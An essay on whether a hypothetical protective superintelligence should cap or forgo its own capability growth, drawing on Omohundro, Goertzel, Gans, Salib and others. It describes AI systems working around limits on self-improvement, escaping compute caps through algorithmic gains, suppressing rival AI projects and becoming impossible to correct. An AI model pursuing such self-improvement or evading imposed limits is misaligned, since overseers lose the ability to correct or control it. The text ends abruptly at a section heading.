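# Whether a protective superintelligence should cap or forgo its own capability growth

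## The guardian and the choice it faces

A guardian is a superintelligent AI whose main task is to protect humanity from existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery. No such system exists, but philosophers and AI researchers have argued about how one should behave, including whether it should keep making itself more capable.

Suppose a guardian has kept the peace for fifty years. It has broken up several attempts to make engineered plagues, and has found and shut down every AI project that might have grown to rival it. Its research now turns up a design for a better version of itself, which would notice threats sooner, plan further ahead, and deal with dangers that the present guardian would not understand. The guardian has checked the design as thoroughly as it can, but there is still a small chance that the new version would want something slightly different.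 If it did, nobody on Earth would be strong enough to correct it. If the guardian sets the design aside, its abilities stay where they are while the world changes, and a group it has overlooked may be building something stronger. The choice will also recur, since the guardian will probably find another design later if it accepts this one, and will still have this one next year if it declines.

An upgrade here means any change that makes the guardian more capable, whether it modifies itself or builds a replacement. The successor is the system that holds the guardian's role after an upgrade, and successor risk is the chance that the successor does not share the guardian's goals. A capability cap is a temporary or permanent limit that the guardian keeps on its own capability or on how fast that capability grows.

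### What kind of system a guardian is

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) repeats the usual definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. This definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. A guardian that met it could stop improving and still be superintelligent, so a capped guardian need not be weak by human standards.

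Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many kinds of task, and it is separate from which goals the system has. A standard example is an AI that wants only to produce as many paperclips as possible. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström holds that a superintelligent machine of this sort could reflect on its goal, and sometimes would, but would rarely or never change it except in special strategic situations. For example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip-maker and gives it an ultimatum to change its goal. The captive works out that obeying would lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. For a guardian, this means that extra capability would not by itself make its goals better or worse. But a guardian weaker than some other AI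 might have to bargain its goals away, which is one reason for it not to fall behind.

Alignment is the work of giving an AI goals that match those of the people it is supposed to serve. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord described the hope that AI systems, in building their own ideal world, would build ours too. He added that the people working directly on this have found it much harder than one might have thought. The guardian's dilemma assumes that this difficulty has been overcome at least once, since the present guardian wants to protect humanity, but it is uncertain whether the guardian's successor will want to as well.

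A guardian able to do its job would probably be a singleton, or close to one. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain. One of Bostrom's examples is a friendly superintelligent machine, provided no other entity is powerful enough to endanger it or thwart its plans. A singleton could rule invisibly, enforcing a few background conditions, such as basic security, and leaving its inhabitants to run the rest of their affairs.

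A singleton can solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves, above all arms races, but it lacks outside correction. When one state among many stagnates, its rivals may overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and the example of better-run neighbours encourages reform. A singleton that has gone bad has no rivals or neighbours to put this pressure on it. Both points bear on whether a guardian should cap its growth. Bostrom's condition about power is relative, so a guardian that stops growing remains a singleton only as long as everyone else stays behind it. And since nothing outside could repair a mistake, one bad upgrade could be enough to turn the guardian from humanity's protector into its greatest danger.

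### Why a cap needs a reason

Most writers on the subject expect a sufficiently advanced AI to improve itself unless something stops it. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and welcomed it. A collection of quotations on organism.earth attributes to him the view that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

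Good's argument establishes that the machine would be able to improve itself, but leaves open whether it would have a motive to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied one in a 2008 conference lecture on what he called the "basic AI drives". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts with any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system was built. Such a system could change its own software and hardware. Few other actions promise as much, because a better algorithm or a faster way of learning helps with every later task. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess, but the same reasoning applies to other goals. As LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains, Bostrom later defended a general version, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any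 final goal.

A drive in this sense is a tendency that will appear unless the design counteracts it. Protecting humanity is like any other goal in this respect, because a more capable guardian could, other things being equal, prevent more catastrophes. Growth is therefore the default for a guardian, and a cap needs to be justified.

Omohundro doubted that designers could impose a cap from outside, and thought that trying to keep the system from improving itself was "a hopeless task". If a change would serve the system's goals, the system will treat any barrier to it as a problem to solve. If designers locked it out of its own code, it would look for a way around the lock. Giving it an aversion to altering its code would work little better, because it could build separate agents to do the forbidden computing, or add a new layer of software on top of the old and improve that instead.

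That conclusion depends on the change actually serving the system's goals. A guardian that judged an upgrade to be a threat to the people it protects would not want it, and so would have no barrier to get around. The same lecture gives a reason for such a judgement. A modification that subtly altered the system's goals would lead it to behave badly, as judged by its present goals, for the whole of its future. Omohundro inferred that these systems would study themselves closely, make their goals explicit and deliberate carefully before changing anything, but not that they would stop modifying themselves. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the physicist Max Tegmark, lists two incentives for an AI with almost any goal, which are to enhance its capability and to make sure that it keeps its goals as it does so. A guardian that could be certain of keeping its goals would have little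 reason not to enhance its capability, so the case for a cap depends on the guardian lacking that certainty.

### Risk that builds up and risk taken in a step

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced two terms that closely fit the guardian's choice. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts, while a step risk comes from making a particular transition and is incurred only once, during the transition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk, because if no one tries to deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A state risk therefore always gives some reason to leave the situation sooner. A step risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because the danger doesn't usually depend on how long the transition takes. Whether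 delay helps depends on the case, for instance on whether the time is used to make the step safer.

If the yearly chance of catastrophe is a constant *h*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, that is about 5% over fifty years and about 63% over a thousand. A single upgrade with a successor risk of 5% would therefore carry about as much risk as fifty years of waiting, all at once. Ten such upgrades, if their risks are independent, give a 40% chance that at least one goes wrong. These figures only illustrate how the two kinds of risk accumulate, and nobody knows the real ones.

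A guardian that stays as it is accumulates state risk from rivals it may fail to notice and from hazards beyond its understanding. It may also undergo goal drift, a gradual change in what a system pursues, which can happen with or without an upgrade. Each upgrade carries a step risk, which is mainly successor risk. If the upgrade goes well, the guardian faces a lower state risk from then on.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the first creation of superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient faces a small chance of death each day, and that risk adds up. An operation carries a much larger chance of immediate death but offers many more years if it succeeds. Whether and when to operate depends, among other things, on how fast the disease progresses and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. The guardian's patient,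 however, has already survived one operation, feels well, and is now offered a second. If the first operation removed most of the danger, there is little left to gain from the second.

The answer therefore depends largely on how much danger remains. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged the state risks of humanity's situation before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. A working guardian should lower those state risks further, which favours keeping its capability where it is. But unlike the world before AI, the world under a guardian may contain technologies far more dangerous than today's, and knowledge of how to build a superintelligence, because someone has already done it.

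### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The earliest detailed proposal for a capped guardian came from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It responds to the worry that machine intelligence will reach a point, called the Singularity, where it improves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer the outcome. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) suggested building a powerful but limited AI to keep the planet under control while humanity works out what kind of Singularity it wants. The Nanny's intelligence would be limited much more than its reach. It would be "mildly superhuman", perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to online and physical surveillance systems across the world, and it would command a huge force of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings.

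The Nanny's preprogrammed goals include a strong inhibition against changing those goals and another against rapidly changing its general intelligence. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and material scarcity. It must stop anyone from developing a technology that threatens its other goals, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misread its instructions. It must also hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Stopping threatening technologies helps the Nanny keep its lead with much less self-improvement than an uncapped guardian would use.

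Goertzel rested the case on five premises:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even if one wanted to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor the world's technology and head off disasters.
4. Building an AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than building something with a predictably high chance of launching a fully positive Singularity.
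5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

The fifth premise is a value judgement. Goertzel considered the other four likely but not certain. The first three support having some kind of guardian but have no bearing on whether it should limit itself. The argument for the cap depends on the fourth premise, which Goertzel defended by saying that keeping an AI's goals fixed through radical self-improvement raises very thorny philosophical and technical problems, and that creating anything massively more intelligent than oneself brings an almost surely irreducible uncertainty. According to LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this premise, arguing that a safe Nanny would need most of the same solutions.

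Goertzel also replied to Omohundro that the arguments for basic drives are mainly evolutionary and apply to an AI that competes for survival with others of roughly equal power, whereas the Nanny would have no equals. This reply is only partly successful. Omohundro's lecture does describe competition as a pressure towards rational behaviour, but the argument for self-improvement does not depend on competition, because a solitary chess robot would also play better chess after an upgrade. If the Nanny refrained from improving itself, the reason would have to lie in its goals, and Goertzel tries to put it there with the inhibition against rapid change.

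The essay acknowledges that the restriction would prevent the Nanny from making itself dramatically more intelligent "via judicious self-modification". The word "judicious" implies that some of the forgone upgrades might be good ones. Goertzel proposed accepting this limit for a limited period. He also granted that the Nanny might misunderstand its goals, including the goal of listening to people who tell it that it has misunderstood them. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

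A cap of this kind could also be permanent. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, described a Nanny that might either prevent the Singularity forever or delay it until humanity understands how to bring it about well. A permanent cap makes most sense if, beyond some level of capability, further improvement adds little protection. Those who favour a temporary cap, Goertzel among them, want the guardian to stop growing while people or machines learn how to take the next step safely. The remaining view is that the guardian should keep growing because the dangers it faces will grow too, and that the effort should go into making its goals survive each upgrade. Omohundro took a similar view of self-improving AI in general, arguing that we should accept that such systems will improve themselves and design them to behave well as they do.

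## What a capability cap would limit

A guardian that decides to stop growing must define what counts as growth. It could become more capable by running on faster hardware, making more copies of itself, learning more about the world, building better specialised tools, adopting new algorithms or a new architecture, or gaining more resources and authority. Some of these changes put its goals at much greater risk than others.

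### Six ways to grow

Faster hardware mainly saves time. A guardian running a hundred times faster could trace a new virus to its source and plan a response in minutes instead of hours. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. But it counts faster hardware as a limited and relatively low-risk kind of improvement, partly because the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. That safeguard hardly applies to a guardian that already has the authority to build factories.

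Greater speed might also change a guardian's priorities. Salib compares a fast AI to a human brain emulation running at very high speed, which would solve problems differently from the original person and find it hard to deal with a slow world. If a guardian ran a thousand times faster than it does now, an hour's conversation with a human adviser would feel like six weeks. It might start consulting people less, even though its code was the same.

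A guardian with a thousand copies can watch a thousand laboratories. An exact copy starts with the same goals as the original, but Salib gives two reasons why copying could still go wrong. First, large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that diverge from their members' goals. Second, a goal may refer to the system that holds it. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy will want to do the bending too, and the two will compete. Salib expects such goals to be the default, because training normally rewards a system for what it does itself. Rewarding it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little. Copies of a guardian may therefore fight over the work instead of sharing it if each wants to be humanity's protector, not just for humanity to be safe.

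People who commented on a shorter version of Salib's argument replied that much improvement needs no successor. An AI could build better processors, improve its understanding of the world or train narrow AIs as tools without putting a new mind in charge. An uploaded human might hesitate to alter the core algorithms of their own thinking but would happily accept more memory or a built-in calculator. The commenters also suggested deleting each copy after its task and forbidding copies of copies, so that none would have time to drift far. Salib granted that some improvements carry less risk, but thought them less likely to transform what an AI can do. A guardian that is already superintelligent may not need such a transformation.

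Knowledge lets a guardian recognise dangers it would otherwise miss. It can gain knowledge by adding reports to a library, which leaves its program unchanged, or by retraining on new material, which alters the system itself. Present AI models owe much of their progress to better training material. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on them. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. A cap that banned new designs but allowed retraining would therefore leave a large source of growth open, along with some of the risk that the guardian's goals would change. Even adding to a library can change what a guardian does while its goal stays the same. If it learned that most plagues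 could be traced to a few fields of research, it might start suppressing those fields.

A specialised tool, such as a program that designs vaccines, can add a lot of protection against one danger without changing the guardian's goals. The risk is that the guardian relies on it too much. A guardian that cannot check a forecasting tool will act on the tool's mistakes. If the tool also recommends plans, it takes over part of the guardian's decision-making, and its aims may differ from the guardian's.

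New algorithms or a new architecture could let a guardian understand hazards that the present one would never grasp, however fast it ran. They may also change the part of the system that holds its goals, so they probably carry the most successor risk. More resources and authority, such as sensors, factories or the legal power to close a laboratory, let the guardian act on what it already knows without changing its software. But they make people less able to resist if its goals turn out to be wrong. Goertzel's AI Nanny, with its modest intelligence and worldwide reach, would have a lot of this kind of power.

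### Growth without a self-improving agent

Capability could also grow without any single agent improving itself. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observes that AI research consists of tasks that people now do. If AI gradually automates all human tasks, it will automate these too, and AI research will speed up. Improvement can take place across separate services, some of which develop, test and upgrade the others. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services.

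The model separates developing a system from using it. A translation service, for example, might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and psychology, but it only translates text and doesn't have to develop AI. A separate service develops it and can test each version thoroughly before release. As Drexler puts it, "stable systems build stable systems". An agent that could transform itself would add little, because the service that develops new services already provides what the agent's self-improvement would.

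A guardian built this way might have one service that looks for engineered viruses, another that looks for hidden AI projects, and others that improve both. Drexler also suggests that AI security services could safely constrain superintelligent agents built later. But the same services could help people build dangerous agents, and Drexler says that the conditions that would keep the whole collection from behaving like an agent need further study. A guardian also has to make decisions, such as when to shut down a laboratory. Drexler expects people to guide how the services are used, but some threats may move too fast for that. If a coordinating service made those decisions instead, we would again have to ask whether that service should grow.

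The services model therefore does not cap capability. Drexler expects basic AI research to be fast and recursive, with the results of each round speeding up the next, while the systems in use stay stable between upgrades. Under this model, a guardian could keep growing without subjecting its own goals to each change.

### Four forms of cap

A cap could take at least four forms. A ceiling sets a maximum level of capability for the guardian. A rate limit restricts how fast its capability can grow. A ban on changing the core freezes the part of the system that holds its goals and makes its decisions, but lets everything around it grow. The strictest form is to forgo all growth. Capability could still rise in some way under all four.

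A frozen core can still improve by spending more computing on each problem. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some current models, without being modified, keep improving as they use more computing per task, even well beyond the most they used per task in training. Tillman adds that this makes dangerous capabilities much harder to test for, since a model that looks safe with little computing may do far more with a lot. A guardian that had tested its core thoroughly at one level of computing would not know how the core would behave with a hundred times as much.

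Forgoing all growth would close this gap, but only if growth could be defined. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, where they look for a definition that AI companies can't escape by relabeling their research. The simplest definition counts everything a company does. They propose a narrower definition that leaves room for safety work, and accept that its boundaries will be fuzzy. If a guardian counted everything it does as growth, it would have to stop studying new threats and could not replace a broken sensor. But if it allows itself to do these things, it will grow, because the new sensor may be better than the old one and it learns from each plot it foils how to deal with the next.

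Even a low rate limit allows large growth over time. Growth of 10% a year multiplies a quantity by about 2.6 in ten years and by nearly 14,000 in a century. Enforcing the limit also requires noticing when growth speeds up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for detecting such changes in simulated test scores. With moderate noise in the data, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. On average, it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. Three months could be a long time for a system that thinks much faster than people do.

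A ceiling needs a measure of capability, and a test stops measuring capability once a system gets everything right. Ho and colleagues partly solved this by putting 179 models and 38 tests of differing difficulty on a single scale. But the overall scores of some models didn't accurately predict their results on particular tests. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images. A guardian could likewise stay under a ceiling on average while far exceeding it in persuasion or weapons design. It would also probably get everything right on any test that people could write.

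### Why limiting computing power does not freeze capability

Since capability is hard to measure, a cap might limit computing power, or compute, instead. People can count chips and meter electricity. But the same compute produces more capability as algorithms and data improve. Ho and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with a simple equation:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability score, *F* is the number of arithmetic operations in its training, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families, each with a common training recipe. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year. If that rate continued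 for three years, a developer could match today's results with about a two-hundredth of the compute.

Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, it would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year. On this estimate, freezing compute would have removed a little less than half of the growth. But the yearly gain in efficiency could be anything from none to fiftyfold, mainly because the three families gave different values of *k*.

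Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They included some that set new performance records, and Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. California's AI safety law uses the same number to define a frontier model, so some very capable models may escape it, as the Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026) points out. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) infers that smaller, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than the drafters of international agreements assumed when they relied on monitoring large ones. A guardian that capped its own compute and policed everyone else's would face this problem with both limits: better algorithms could keep raising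 its own capability under the cap, and could make other systems dangerous below the level it monitored.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through trial and feedback. Radar Digital gives an example from Kaplan's data, in which three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

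Limiting compute would still slow growth, because researchers need it to test their ideas. In an 11-week study of Anthropic, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the labour alone makes progress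 about 3.5 times faster, while ten times both makes it ten times faster.

Some new algorithms need large amounts of compute to be worth using. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for a design that might make small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A low limit on compute would therefore also hold back some algorithmic gains.

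A limit on research compute is better suited to slowing a guardian's capability growth than to capping it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a limit for AI companies. The companies would disclose how they divide up their compute, let an independent auditor check, and move much of it from capability research to other uses. Larsen and Dean estimate that holding capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They consider that delay insufficient on its own and would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement.

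### Whether the guardian would keep to its cap

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to work around any barrier to improvement, and companies under a limit may behave similarly. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan warned that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. Capability growth could thus shift to methods the limit does not cover without anyone breaking the rule.

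How strongly a guardian would be driven to improve itself depends on its goals. Drexler argues that this drive comes with goals that are indefinite in scope and concern the indefinite future. Even a highly intelligent system need not have it if its task is bounded, such as translating a document. Protecting humanity for as long as it exists is about as unbounded as a goal can be. If designers added a cap to that goal as a separate rule, the guardian would have a lasting reason to interpret the rule narrowly.

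A guardian that adopted the cap itself because it was concerned about successor risk would not want to get around it by redesigning its core. But it would not object to growth it thought safe, such as faster chips or a better vaccine designer. It might have good reason to build one more tool in an emergency, and after many emergencies the tools could add up to a much more capable system that nobody had examined as a whole. A separate monitor with the limited task of comparing each year's system with the last might catch this. But a monitor that never improved might become unable to assess the guardian's tools, and one that did improve would need its own cap.

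### A frozen core with a thousand times more copies

Suppose a guardian freezes its core for ten years. In that time it increases the number of copies of the core a thousandfold and builds new tools, including vaccine designers, satellite monitors and a planner that is better than the core at long-term strategy.

Suppose a guardian leaves its core unchanged but increases its number of copies a thousandfold in ten years. It has obeyed a ban on core changes, but it has broken a promise to forgo all growth and has probably passed any ceiling set near its original capability. Whether it has broken a rate limit depends on the permitted pace, since its copies have doubled about once a year. The guardian can now achieve far more than before, so it is not capped in the ordinary sense.

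How much protection the guardian gains from extra copies depends on the threat. Suppose one copy has a 1% chance of finding a hidden AI project. If a thousand copies searched independently, the chance that at least one found it would be above 99.99%. But copies of the same core have the same blind spots, so if the project is hidden in a way the core cannot conceive of, all thousand will miss it. More copies therefore help most when there is too much for one copy to watch, and much less when the guardian does not know what to look for.

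The copies could also do research. In Tadepalli's model, a thousand times the labour with the same compute for experiments would make software progress about 45 times faster. This extrapolates the formula far beyond any evidence for it, but it shows how software could improve rapidly while the core stayed frozen. The ban would only prevent the resulting designs from being used in the core, so the tools could still use them.

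The planner is the most serious threat to the guardian's goals. The core still decides as long as it can check the planner's plans and reject bad ones. But if the plans become too complicated to check and the core approves them anyway, the planner has taken over much of the guardian's role and is effectively its successor. To prevent this, the cap would also have to bar the core from acting on plans it cannot evaluate. Checking a plan is often easier than finding one, so the planner would still be useful. But the guardian would have to reject any plan it could not understand, including some that might have saved the people it protects.

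## How an upgrade could change the guardian's goals

A guardian with a better core could understand plans that the present one has to reject. But the new core might have different goals, and the old guardian would be too weak to overrule it. Anyone who builds a system stronger than themselves has to get its goals right beforehand. People face this problem when they build advanced AI, and the case for freezing the guardian's capabilities rests on the claim that an AI building its own successor would face it too.

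### An AI that declines more power

The economist Joshua Gans put this claim into a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), first circulated in 2017. The model starts from a "jungle" economy, where agents get goods through strength instead of trade. A stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns without spending any resources, and weaker agents cannot band together. Human strength runs from 0 to 1. An AI that wants only paperclips enters with no strength and no resources, but it can spend whatever it obtains on becoming stronger. If each gain in strength brings in more resources than the AI spent on it, the AI keeps getting stronger until it has taken everything.

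This version assumes that the AI can strengthen itself directly. Gans then adds two assumptions. Under A1, an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals of their own. Under A2, gaining power takes special abilities, so the paperclip-maker would have to switch on an AI that specialises in accumulating power. Gans defines a control problem by three conditions:

1. The new AI's interests differ from those of the agent that switches it on.
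2. The new AI wants more resources than that agent and everyone weaker hold between them.
3. The new AI is stronger than that agent.

A power-accumulating AI meets all three conditions. It would seize the paperclip-maker's resources and use them to gain more power, leaving nothing for paperclips, whereas the paperclip-maker can make at least some without it. Gans therefore concludes, in Proposition 3, that no AI with another goal will switch on an AI whose goal is to accumulate power. The paperclip-maker will still use research AIs, because it can withhold resources from them and because they would refuse to switch on a power-accumulator for the same reason.

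The result depends heavily on A1. If an AI can improve itself while remaining one agent with one goal, it has no second party to fear and takes everything after all. Gans accepts this, and leaves open whether an AI could commit its later self to its original goals. The result also assumes that the AI cannot give its specialist the right goal. Gans argues that even a power-accumulator built to hand over its gains and then stop could never be sure its work was finished, so it would keep itself running and gathering power. This argument depends on an AI being no better than people at specifying goals. Salib considers both assumptions highly debatable.

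The model describes a more extreme case than a guardian would face. The power-accumulator is certain to ruin the paperclip-maker, so refusing is an easy choice. A guardian's successor would have only some chance of wanting the wrong thing, and if it wanted the right thing, it would protect people better than the guardian could. Gans's second condition also allows a milder outcome, since a successor with slightly different goals and modest needs might leave people largely alone. But a system that tries to prevent every catastrophe could use almost any amount of surveillance, computing and industry.

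### The bender and the caster

Salib reaches a similar conclusion without A1, so the argument also covers an AI that retrains itself. The argument relies on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that coincided with the intended one during training, and keeps pursuing it when the two no longer coincide. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took a key. In training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

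Suppose that training has rewarded an AI for making paperclips, which it has always done by bending metal, and that it has come to value bending. It builds a more capable successor and trains it with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement as measured by the reward, but the first AI would see it as a rival that uses up the world's metal on something worthless. Reusing the reward did not reproduce the first AI's goal. To copy that goal, the AI would have to find it among the billions of numbers in its network, which people cannot yet do reliably.

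Salib gives several reasons to expect misgeneralization by default. Many different goals earn the same reward in training, and a concrete goal is easier to plan around than an abstract one. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, for example, but people mostly plan around things like food. The argument is about systems trained like today's. A guardian whose goals sat in a separate, readable part of its program could copy them exactly into its successor, but a successor with different concepts might still interpret a word like "harm" differently.

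Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk of doing so, and align a stronger system with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause | High |
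| Risk, improvement, alignment | Pauses until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has both of the other abilities | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely. Recognising the risk is easiest, since most people can follow the argument and GPT-4 could already explain it. Improving an AI takes the same understanding plus expert skill. Alignment is hardest, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is also aligned. Salib therefore predicted in 2024 that progress would level off for a while once AIs reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

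AIs have not been given that choice, so the prediction is hard to test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May. Models that can explain the danger are helping to build their successors. This is weak evidence about an agent free to follow its own goals, because people direct the work and train the models to be helpful. But it does show that recognising a risk is not always enough to make a system stop. People also understand the risk and build stronger AI anyway, which Salib attributes partly to an arms race. A guardian with no rivals would not face that pressure.

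### When the duty is to others

A guardian doesn't share the paperclip-maker's reason to fear any successor that would take its resources or switch it off. Salib remarks that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a stronger system that fully shared its highest priorities. A guardian should also accept replacement if that would make people safer.

A guardian with a duty to others also shouldn't judge a successor only by whether it shares the guardian's goals. Suppose a guardian was rewarded in training for saving lives and came to value stopping attacks, while a successor trained the same way came to value keeping people away from anything dangerous. Each would regard the other as defective, and people might prefer either or neither. If the guardian rejected every successor that differed from itself, it would be protecting its own interpretation of its duty, which could be wrong. It would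 do better to ask people what they want while they can still refuse the upgrade, and compare both interpretations with their answers.

Pausing is also less obviously safe for a guardian than for a paperclip-maker, which loses only paperclips by waiting. While a guardian waits, people are exposed to hazards it can't yet handle, but if it upgrades, they bear the risk of a bad successor. Salib's argument gives the guardian good reason to fear that risk, but doesn't establish how much danger people should bear to avoid it.

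### How small errors can grow

Gans and Salib mostly consider one successor at a time. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent that can rewrite itself at every step. The agent chooses both an action and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow at the next step. Each step yields between 0 and 1 units of value, and the agent discounts value by a factor γ, a little below 1, for each step of delay. It can therefore expect at most 1/(1 − γ) from any point onwards. Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent of this kind loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself, because it would never adopt a policy that was worse by its present goals.

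Tětek and colleagues ask what happens if the agent is only nearly perfect. Suppose its choice at the outset, including the policy it adopts, comes within a small amount ε of the best possible expected value. By step *t*, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss can grow because of discounting. Judged from the start, a loss at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) of its full size, so a disaster far enough ahead looks like a small mistake. With γ = 0.99, the agent can expect at most 100 units. If ε is 0.1, the possible loss doubles about every 69 steps and reaches the full 100 after about 690, when the agent may be worthless by its original standard.

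Mistaken knowledge does not have this effect. Suppose an agent always chooses what it judges best, but has a slightly wrong picture of the world or of what people value. It judges every rewrite of itself by its current, nearly correct standard, so it has no reason to adopt a worse standard. If it misjudges the value of each step by at most 0.01, it can lose at most 2 of the 100 units, however long it runs.

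These are worst-case limits, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly. They assume the agent has unlimited freedom to rewrite itself and that nobody can correct it. A guardian at the head of a singleton would also be nearly impossible to correct. It is less certain that it would discount the future. If it cared about people in the distant future as much as people today, its γ would be very close to 1, and any decay would be slow. But it might have to discount anyway, because planning for the distant future could take more computing power than it has.

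The result supports a narrower restriction than a capability cap. The damage comes from changes in policy, which an agent can make without becoming more capable. Faster chips, on the other hand, could increase capability without changing the policy. A guardian worried about this kind of decay should restrict changes in how it makes decisions, whether or not they make it more capable.

Errors can also pass from one version to the next. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, compares them to mutations. Bugs that do not harm performance are hard to detect, and they may accumulate until the system can no longer judge its next version properly. Yampolskiy also cites Löb's theorem, which implies that a sufficiently expressive formal system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. A guardian that trusted only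 proofs could therefore not fully verify a successor that reasoned as it does, though it could still prove narrower facts about the successor and test the rest. Yampolskiy suspects that slightly modified code is easier to prove safe than entirely new code, which favours small upgrades.

### Testing a stronger successor

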